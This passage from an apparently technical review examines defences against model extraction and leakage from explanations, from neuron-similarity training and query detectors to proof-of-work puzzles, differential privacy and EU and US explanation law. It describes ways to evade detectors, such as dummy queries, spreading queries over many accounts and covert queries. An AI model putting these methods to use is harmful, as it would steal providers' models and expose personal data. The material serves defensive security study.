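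Noise also makes the scores less useful to customers. A provider might limit this harm by adding only noise that leaves the predicted label unchanged, but an attacker can then ignore the scores and use a label-only attack. *D-ADD* (2025) makes the same point about distillation, where keeping only the most likely class removes such noise completely.

### Training similar neurons

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, proposed the first defence designed specifically against the layer-by-layer attacks. It leaves the answers alone and changes how the owner trains the network. Their method, TraintoDefend, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

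λ · Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

The sum runs over pairs of neurons in the same layer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the neurons towards similar weights, so they should switch on and off together. If two neurons switch at the same point, the gradient jumps by v₁w₁ + v₂w₂, and the attacker cannot separate the two sets of weights. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, since the attacks must recover it before they can reach the others.

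An existing attack had extracted 13 small networks in 14 minutes to 4 hours each. After the networks were retrained with the penalty, the attack failed to extract any of them within 48 hours. On the seven networks trained on MNIST, accuracy changed by between −0.92 and +0.83 percentage points. The protected networks run as fast as ordinary ones, so the main drawbacks are the retraining and a possible small loss of accuracy.

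The argument for the defence has a gap. If two neurons have identical weights and biases, the jump is (v₁ + v₂)·w, which still gives the correct direction. A single neuron with outgoing weight v₁ + v₂ can replace both without changing any output. If the neurons are only similar, they switch at slightly different inputs, so a small enough step crosses one boundary without crossing the other.

Kurian and Aysu also estimated the attack's probability of success from the share of random inputs at which only one of two neurons is active. For one network, the penalty reduced this estimate from 0.74 to 0.0017. However, the attack searches for critical points and takes tiny steps around them, rather than waiting for a random input to fall between the two neurons' boundaries. Kurian and Aysu acknowledge that their defence does not improve theoretical security. In NC State's announcement, *Researchers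 Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, Aysu predicted that attackers would eventually find a way around security measures.

In *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (November 2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues described an attack on the TraintoDefend defence. They first checked whether neurons in six protected networks really switched together. They took steps in 1,571 directions around each critical point. Steps of up to about 0.00003 never crossed the boundaries of two first-layer neurons. Steps of 0.001 sometimes did, but in at most 3.4% of cases for any network.

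The old attack failed at a later stage, when it grouped signatures by neuron. It treated two signatures as belonging to the same neuron if about ten of their 784 normalised weights agreed, even if the rest differed widely. One false match was enough to merge two groups. In the four protected networks that Wu and colleagues examined for this error, the rule merged every first-layer neuron into one group. It made no such mistakes in ordinary networks. When the attack found too few groups, it collected more critical points, which created more opportunities for false matches, so running it for 48 hours could not solve the problem.

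The new attack, SimBreak, compares all the weights that two signatures have in common. A rule that requires three matching weights would combine the signatures (1, −2, 3, 1) and (1, −2, 3, 4). SimBreak instead scales the second signature by 0.6, the factor that brings it closest to the first. This leaves a difference of 53% of the first signature's length, far more than measurement error could explain, so the signatures must come from different neurons. SimBreak also checks that the biases agree at the same scale, which lets it distinguish neurons with parallel boundaries.

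With this change, the attack recovered 100% of first-layer signatures on all six networks, up from 0%. The relative error was at most 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the attack needed only about 27 to 200 critical points per network.

Wu and colleagues tested only first-layer signatures, on MNIST networks that returned raw outputs. They did not recover the signs or the later layers. TraintoDefend may still hinder those steps, because Foerster and colleagues found that signs are hardest to determine for neurons that resemble others in their layer. SimBreak removed the obstacle that had stopped the earlier attack, but no one has yet shown a complete extraction of a protected network.

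### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider can also look for extraction in the pattern of a customer's queries. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures the distance from each new query to the closest earlier query with the same predicted label. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers who alter inputs by a fixed amount produce many nearly identical distances, which distort the curve. After 100 queries, PRADA starts checking how well the distances fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit falls below a threshold.

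On an MNIST classifier, PRADA detected two attacks after 120 and 130 queries, the first 100 of which were ordinary images in each attack. It detected a third attack, which searches along lines for the decision boundary, after 5,560 queries, the first 5,000 of which were random. PRADA raised no false alarms on the simulated customers.

The results were less clear for a traffic-sign classifier. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, PRADA missed one attack whose step sizes resembled the distances between ordinary images. A stricter threshold caught it after 440 queries, but caused many false alarms when the simulated customer was a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

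Attackers who know the method can hide their queries among others that restore the bell curve of distances. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten additional queries for every useful one. An attack with 1,600 queries would need between 4,764 and 14,274 extra ones. This is a lower limit because they calculated the distances the attacker would need without constructing inputs that produce them. Several simple ways of constructing such inputs failed.

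Other attacks avoid detection by PRADA without dummy queries. *D-ADD* reports that PRADA misses attacks that copy a classifier using real images from another dataset. In *ES Attack*, PRADA flagged none of 300,000 artificial images.

These tests mostly cover attacks that train a copy of the model. The layer-by-layer attacks send long series of almost identical inputs, so they should be much easier to recognise, at least when all the queries come from one account. A few ordinary-looking records are enough to extract a linear model, so that attack need not show such a pattern.

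Stricter detection also causes more false alarms. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al., 2023) gives upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of detectors that remember earlier queries. It covers attacks that search for inputs to fool a classifier, but a provider trying to detect extraction faces the same trade-off between detection and false alarms.

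### Rate limits and many accounts

Limiting the number of queries is simple and does not reduce the quality of the answers. At 10,000 queries per account per day, the 3-million-query attack on the 784-128-1 network would take 300 days, and the 300-million-query attack on a network with eight hidden layers would take 82 years. But a limit low enough to stop extraction may also affect large customers, and even a strict limit does not protect a linear model, which takes very few queries to extract.

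An attacker can avoid the limit by using more accounts. With about 24,000 accounts, the number Anthropic linked to distillation, the 82-year attack would take little more than a day. The label-only attack on six hidden layers, which needs 106 billion queries, would still take more than a year.

An attacker can defeat detectors that examine each customer separately by using multiple accounts. The attacker could send the two queries needed for a finite difference from different accounts, so that neither account submits a suspicious pair. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, the companies they accused of distillation spread their requests over several providers and over resellers that hide customer details, and used software that automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one.

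Research in 2026 has therefore turned to traffic from many accounts at once. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (2026) compares earlier legitimate traffic with batches of incoming queries, some of which mix an attacker's queries with those of ordinary customers. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studies populations of customers in which as few as 0.5% work together, and measures the burden of avoiding detection. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) focuses on the dispatchers that divide queries among accounts.

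Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) described early evidence that new methods had reduced the data collected by distillers by about 90% to 99%. This is the company's own estimate, and it concerns distillation rather than parameter recovery. A similar reduction would make parameter recovery take 10 to 100 times as long, which would matter for a deep network but not for a linear model.

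### Queries that look random

Some detectors assume that ordinary queries reveal too little to copy a model. An attacker who chooses the inputs can quickly learn many kinds of function that no known efficient method can learn from random examples. A detector that allowed only random-looking queries would therefore seem to prevent extraction.

Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, showed that an attacker can hide chosen queries among apparently random ones. Suppose that a model takes four bits and returns 1 if exactly one of the first and last bits is 1. The attacker wants the answer for 1000 without submitting it:

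1. The attacker submits two random inputs, 1010 and 0111, and receives 1 for both.
2. Adding these inputs bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, gives the mask 1101.
3. The attacker adds the mask to 1000, submits the result, 0101, and receives 1.
4. Adding the three answers in the same way gives 1, which is the answer for 1000.

A provider could find the hidden query in this small example by trying different combinations. In the real method, the inputs are much longer, and the attacker makes the mask by combining a secret selection of random inputs and flipping a few bits. Distinguishing such masks from random bits is the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem, which cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The flipped bits sometimes make the recovered answer wrong, but the attacker can repeat the query with new masks.

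Canetti and Karchmer extended this method to decision trees. If learning parity with noise is as hard as cryptographers believe, an efficient monitor can learn no more from the attacker's queries and answers than it could from random examples.

*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (Karchmer, 2023) examines detectors that only observe queries. A useful detector should be complete, meaning that it lets honest customers use the model freely, and sound, meaning that it stops anyone who tries to extract the model. Karchmer proved that, under a strong version of the learning parity with noise (LPN) assumption, no efficient detector of this kind can have even a basic form of completeness and also be sound for all models that a decision tree of moderate size can represent.

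The theorem applies less well to many real services, because the hidden queries look like random strings of bits and blend in only if honest customers might send such strings. A provider of a face classifier could reject images of random pixels without turning away any real customers. Karchmer extended the method to some other input distributions, but only where the features are independent and the model depends on very few of them. The results concern learning a decision tree's behaviour, and do not show how to hide the queries that recover a ReLU network's weights.

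### Making queries more expensive

A provider can make extraction take more computation without deciding who is an attacker. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) do this in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* by requiring the customer's computer to solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The computer must find a string of characters whose hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, begins with k zero bits. This takes about 2^k attempts on average, while the provider can check the solution by computing one hash.

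The puzzles become harder when a customer appears to be learning an unusual amount. To estimate this, the provider trains 50 to 250 additional models and takes a vote among them on each query. Disagreement suggests that the answer reveals more. The provider adds up these estimates and compares the total with that of an ordinary customer who has sent the same number of queries. The time needed to solve the puzzle grows as 1.0075^x, where x is the difference between the two totals.

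The table shows the results for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary customer sends random images of the kind the classifier was built for. The last column gives the accuracy of a copy trained on the classifier's answers.

| Who sends the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 182 seconds | 65.7% |
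| Attacker with images from CIFAR-100 | 9,000 | 148 seconds | 6.6 hours | 64.0% |
| Attacker with artificial images | 20 million | 3.7 days | 34 days | 87.2% |
| Attacker with suitable real images (MixMatch) | 8,000 | 132 seconds | 163 seconds | 91.7% |

The puzzles greatly slowed attackers who lacked suitable images. But the most successful attack, MixMatch, took only 31 seconds longer, because its queries looked like those of an ordinary customer. It also learned from images it never submitted. Dziedzic and colleagues tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker chose queries expected to trigger easier puzzles, but this usually made the copy less accurate.

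All the tests used attacks that train a copy of the model. Parameter recovery in deep networks uses many unnatural inputs, on which the voting models would probably disagree, so the puzzles might slow it considerably. The puzzles would hardly affect someone who extracts a linear model from a few dozen ordinary records.

An attacker can also weaken the method by using multiple accounts, because the difficulty depends on each customer's total. If x reaches 1,000 in one account, the puzzle takes about 1,760 times as long as when x is zero. Dividing the same excess among ten accounts reduces this factor to 2.1 for each account's puzzles. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest setting the difficulty separately for each query, but leave this for future work. The puzzles also waste energy and favour customers with faster computers.

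### Proving that a model is a copy

A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was extracted, though it does not prevent extraction. The owner makes the model give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives the same ones. A functionally equivalent copy reproduces the watermark. But an attacker who has the weights can retrain the copy, and Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) warn in *Proof-of-Learning* that attackers may remove watermarks or make them ineffective.

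Jia and colleagues propose that owners also keep a record of how the weights changed during training. Someone who computed only the final weights from queries would not have this record, so the owner can use it in a dispute over who trained the model. Neither method helps if an attacker keeps the copy private, because the owner must first discover it.

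## Limiting leakage from explanations that must be given

An explanation is useful only if it is true of the model, and every true statement about a model rules out some of the models it could have been. If a lender tells an applicant "your income counted against you", the applicant can rule out every model that ignores income. Giving all applicants the same explanation would prevent this leak, but it wouldn't explain any of the decisions. A provider that has to explain its decisions therefore cannot stop the leak completely and can only choose what to reveal and to whom.

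Explanations that are easy for people to understand can also help attackers. Allana and colleagues point out that ordinary users find feature scores hard to understand, but easily understand examples such as counterfactuals. However, an exact counterfactual also gives an attacker a point on the decision boundary.

### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues (2026) distinguish five ways in which an attacker can get hold of an explanation. Each calls for different defences.

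| How the attacker gets the explanation | Example | Defences that can help | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service returns it | A lender's interface returns a counterfactual with each decision | Less detailed or altered explanations, query limits | Attacks that need few queries or use many accounts |
| The attacker computes it | KernelSHAP, run on the service's predictions | Less precise predictions, obstacles to training a copy | Whatever the remaining predictions reveal |
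| It leaks from another person | A customer posts a Shapley report online | Encryption, access controls, early deletion | Reports that customers choose to share |
| The attacker has privileged access | An auditor sees how each training record affected the model | Restricted access to the model and its training data | Misuse by people who need the access |
| The provider publishes a global summary | A decision tree that imitates the whole model | Privacy tests before publication | Anything the tests miss, since nobody can recall the summary |

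Oksuz and colleagues report that, in some tests, Naretto and co-authors identified training records more easily from a published summary of a classifier than from the classifier itself.

Protecting one output leaves the others exposed. MemGuard, for example, alters a classifier's probabilities to hide which records were in the training data, but it does not alter the classifier's explanations. Oksuz and colleagues report that an attack guided by importance scores still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 against MemGuard, where 0.5 is guessing. Conversely, altering the returned explanations does not stop an attacker who computes explanations from the predictions.

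An attacker who obtains another person's leaked explanation may want that person's data rather than the model. Query limits then help little, because the attacker needs only the leaked explanation and some practice on their own data.

### Coarser, sparser and noisier explanations

A provider can make an explanation coarser by rounding the scores or scoring groups of features together, and sparser by leaving out the small scores.

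Rounding Shapley scores alone does little to protect a linear model. An attacker can recover each weight by subtracting a feature's scores for two inputs and dividing by the difference in the feature's values. If the service rounds each score to a whole number, the difference between two scores is off by at most 1, so when the feature's values differ by 100, the weight is off by at most 0.01. Listing the features with the largest scores, but not the scores themselves, is more effective because the attacker then has no scores to subtract.

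*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of altering 15 kinds of explanation for image classifiers. It measured leakage about the training data, not extraction. The attacker saw only an explanation and had to guess whether the image it explained was in the training set. Leakage was the share of training images the attack identified while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other images.

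For explanation methods with adjustable settings, Ben Hmida and colleagues searched for settings that leaked less. SHAP, for example, leaked less when it divided the image into fewer, larger segments, although its explanations then became less stable. For methods without settings, they changed the scores in three steps:

1. Clipping limits extreme scores. With a limit of 0.5, the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.3 become 0.5, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.3.
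2. Masking sets small scores to zero. With a threshold of 0.1, the third score becomes 0.
3. The service adds a small random number to every score.

They report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95%, though the individual results they list are somewhat higher, from about 54% to 100%. For SHAP on traffic signs, the share of training images identified fell from 28.8% to 0.3%. For Anchors, which explains a decision by giving a set of features sufficient to determine it, the share on CIFAR-100 fell only from 43% to 20%.

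The reported loss of usefulness averaged at most 3.3% across the eight cases in which usefulness fell, and the largest single loss was 8.4%. In most cases, usefulness appeared to improve.

These figures are hard to interpret because Ben Hmida and colleagues measured usefulness by stability, or how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. An explanation that gave every pixel the same score would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. In one test on traffic signs, adding noise alone appeared to make two kinds of explanation 85% and 88% more stable, although random noise adds no information about a decision. Masking alone stopped nearly all the leakage but made the same explanations 65% and 114% less stable. A small change in the image can push a score across the threshold, making it appear or disappear.

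The main attack also assumed that the attacker already had some of the training images. When the attacker had none, the attack identified 5.7% of training images from SmoothGrad explanations of CIFAR-10, down from 10.4%, but it did slightly better with some other methods.

The same changes would do less to stop extraction. Suppose a linear model has weights 2, −0.5 and 4, and the service returns its gradient. Clipping at 1 gives 1, −0.5 and 1, which hides the size of the first and third weights but reveals the second exactly. If the service adds noise instead, the attacker can average it away over different inputs, because the gradient of a linear model is the same everywhere. Oksuz and colleagues warn that researchers often test altered explanations only against a fixed attack, not against one that combines many noisy answers.

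They also describe a direct test on extraction by Yan and co-authors, whose attack trains a copy to match an image classifier's predictions and its explanations. Perturbing the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by only 0.49 percentage points on SVHN and 0.65 on CIFAR-10. The changes may have been small because the perturbed explanations still contained what the attacker needed, or because the attack relied mostly on the predictions. Running the same attack without any explanations would show which.

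### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a service releases. Suppose that two datasets D and D′ differ in a single record. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The privacy budget is ε, and δ is a small extra allowance. If δ is zero and ε is 0.1, one record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. If ε is 8, the factor is about 2,981. Budgets add up across releases from the same data, so ten releases at ε = 0.1 use a total budget of up to 1. A service that draws on the same private records for each new explanation must therefore add more noise or eventually stop giving explanations.

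SHAP is a simple example because it compares each customer with the averages of a background dataset. If this dataset contains 1,000 people with incomes between $0 and $200,000, replacing one person changes the average income by at most $200. Adding noise with a typical size of $200/ε makes the average differentially private, so a privacy budget of ε = 0.1 requires noise of about $2,000. The service can use this noisy average in every later explanation without using more of the budget, because anything it computes from a differentially private result without going back to the data is also differentially private.

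Adding noise to the average protects the people in the dataset but not the model, because an attacker who subtracts one explanation from another still cancels the noisy average they share.

A provider can also train the whole model with differential privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the effect of each training example on the gradient and adds noise at every step. Oksuz and colleagues explain that the guarantee extends to explanations computed from the model alone. But it covers only the training records, so it does not protect a new customer whose Shapley report reveals their income or stop anyone from copying the model.

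Ben Hmida and colleagues compared their own changes with DP-SGD at privacy budgets of 8 to 10. DP-SGD often reduced leakage about as much, but it made the classifiers 2.5% to 10% worse. DP-SGD did poorly with ProtoDash, which explains a decision by showing representative examples. The attack still identified 12% to 14% of training images, compared with none when Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted ProtoDash's settings instead. One likely reason is that ProtoDash selects its examples from stored data, which DP-SGD's guarantee for the model does not cover.

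Such large privacy budgets also guarantee very little. At ε = 8, the guarantee only limits the share of members an attack can identify to about 2,981 (e^8) times the share of non-members it wrongly flags. An attack that wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members could therefore, in theory, identify every member. The evidence for the protection seen in these tests comes mostly from experiments with particular attacks.

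### Private counterfactuals

Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations*, applied differential privacy to the program that produces counterfactuals. One network turns a person's record into a similar record that should get a different decision, and another judges whether the result looks real. They trained the first network with clipped and noisy gradients so that no single record could affect it much. They wanted to prevent it from producing near-copies of real people's data.

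In their extraction experiment, the attacker sent random inputs to a classifier with 16 hidden layers and trained a smaller copy on the counterfactuals it returned. On a set of consumer credit records, with 50 to 200 queries, the copy agreed with the classifier on 83% to 87% of test records when the counterfactuals were ordinary, and on 60% to 75% when they were private.

With private counterfactuals, the attacker's copy was about as accurate as it was without any counterfactuals. On credit card fraud data, agreement ranged from 63% to 82% with private counterfactuals and from 60% to 81% with none, depending on the number of queries. On housing data, private counterfactuals made the copy worse, with agreement reaching at most 68%, compared with 75% without them. An attacker who noticed this would ignore the counterfactuals, so the defence cannot reduce agreement below the level the attacker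 could reach without them.

Differential privacy does not guarantee protection against model extraction, because it protects the people whose records trained the generator, not the classifier's decision boundary. The copies were worse because the noisy generator happened to produce less informative points. Ezzeddine and colleagues acknowledge that the counterfactuals were also worse as explanations, but consider their quality acceptable.

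A different attack might recover much of what the noise hides. If the model still gives a private counterfactual a different decision than the original input, the attacker can search the line between them for the decision boundary, as with robust counterfactuals. The attacker in the experiment trained directly on the counterfactuals and did not try this.

A later experiment by Ezzeddine and co-authors did measure leakage of personal data. Oksuz and colleagues report that counterfactuals helped an attack identify training records, raising its accuracy from 58% to 77% on recordings of brain activity. Differential privacy reduced the leakage but also somewhat reduced usefulness.

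### The right to an explanation in Europe

Some providers cannot avoid leakage by declining to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a mobile phone operator's refusal to give a woman a €10-a-month contract. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company had told her only that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and it argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further details. The information she received suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment had found the opposite.

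An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that the company had to disclose four things:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check the answer. Anyone with the formula and a complete set of values and intervals could calculate scores for other people, which would amount to extracting the model without querying it.

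The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

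This suggestion resembles a counterfactual, but the court did not ask for the closest possible one. A lender might be able to comply by giving a rounded figure, such as "about €200 more income a month", which reveals less about the boundary than the exact threshold would. How much detail the law requires is still debatable. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that an explanation should arguably cover how raw data become feature values and how those values become scores. For a simple points system, such an explanation would reveal almost the whole model.

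A company cannot refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling also bars national laws that generally deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Sensitive details can therefore go to a few officials instead of the public, so the risk comes from the officials' privileged access rather than from the returned explanation. Confidentiality rules can protect the details these officials receive without making them less accurate.

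Because the company must describe what it actually did, adding noise to explanations is also a doubtful defence. If two factors lowered an applicant's score by 0.50 and 0.48, and the service added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each figure, it would put them in the wrong order about 44% of the time. A rounded or shortened explanation is less informative but can still be true.

### Two duties under the AI Act

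Article 15 of the *EU AI Act* requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure, with measures against attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, significantly affects them. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank may therefore have to explain a model that another company built and wants to keep secret.

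The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation (European Union, 2024, recital 171). The recital also describes decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, so the right can apply where a person makes the final decision. The GDPR right that the court interpreted, by contrast, concerns fully automated decisions.

The two articles apply from different dates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the part of the AI Act containing Article 15 will apply from December 2, 2027, to the systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit assessment.

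The European Union originally set Article 86 to apply from August 2, 2026. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the new regulation leaves dates unchanged unless it amends them, so the right to an explanation appears to apply already. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear how much people can achieve with this right before then.

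### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law requires less detail. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and a lender may name a factor, such as length of residence, without explaining how it counted against them.

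One method the commentary describes for choosing the reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average applicant. For a linear model, these are the features with the most negative Shapley scores. The notice names those features but leaves out the numbers.

Suppose that a linear model uses income, debt and savings, with weights 2, −0.5 and 4 and averages 1, 2 and 0.5. An applicant with the values 0, 3 and 0.25 falls below the average by 2 points for income, 0.5 for debt and 1 for savings. If the lender refuses the application because the total is 2.025 points too low, it could explain the decision in any of these ways:

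| Explanation | What the applicant receives | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two main reasons | Income, savings | Which two features lowered the score most, but no weights |
| Gradient of the score | 2, −0.5, 4 | Every weight |
| Exact counterfactual, by straight-line distance | Income +0.2, debt −0.05, savings +0.4 | Every weight up to a common factor, and the position of the boundary |

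The difference is larger when the model has more features. With 20 features, there are 116,280 ordered lists of four reasons, so each notice carries at most about 17 bits. A gradient with 20 numbers of 32 bits each can carry up to 640 bits. The counterfactual is the most useful of the three for an applicant who wants to know what to change, while the list gives little practical guidance.

An attacker who could request many lists could still recover the weights by finding where two reasons swap places, which is where they lower the score equally. In the example, income and savings tie when both are 0, and again when income is −1 and savings are −0.5. Lowering income by 1 lowers the savings value at the tie by 0.5, so income has half the weight of savings.

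An interface that returned ranked reasons instantly would make this search practical, but it would usually return the decision too, and decisions alone are enough to extract a linear model. An attacker could make far fewer queries to a lender that sends notices only to real applicants, up to 30 days after they apply, because each query would require another credit application.
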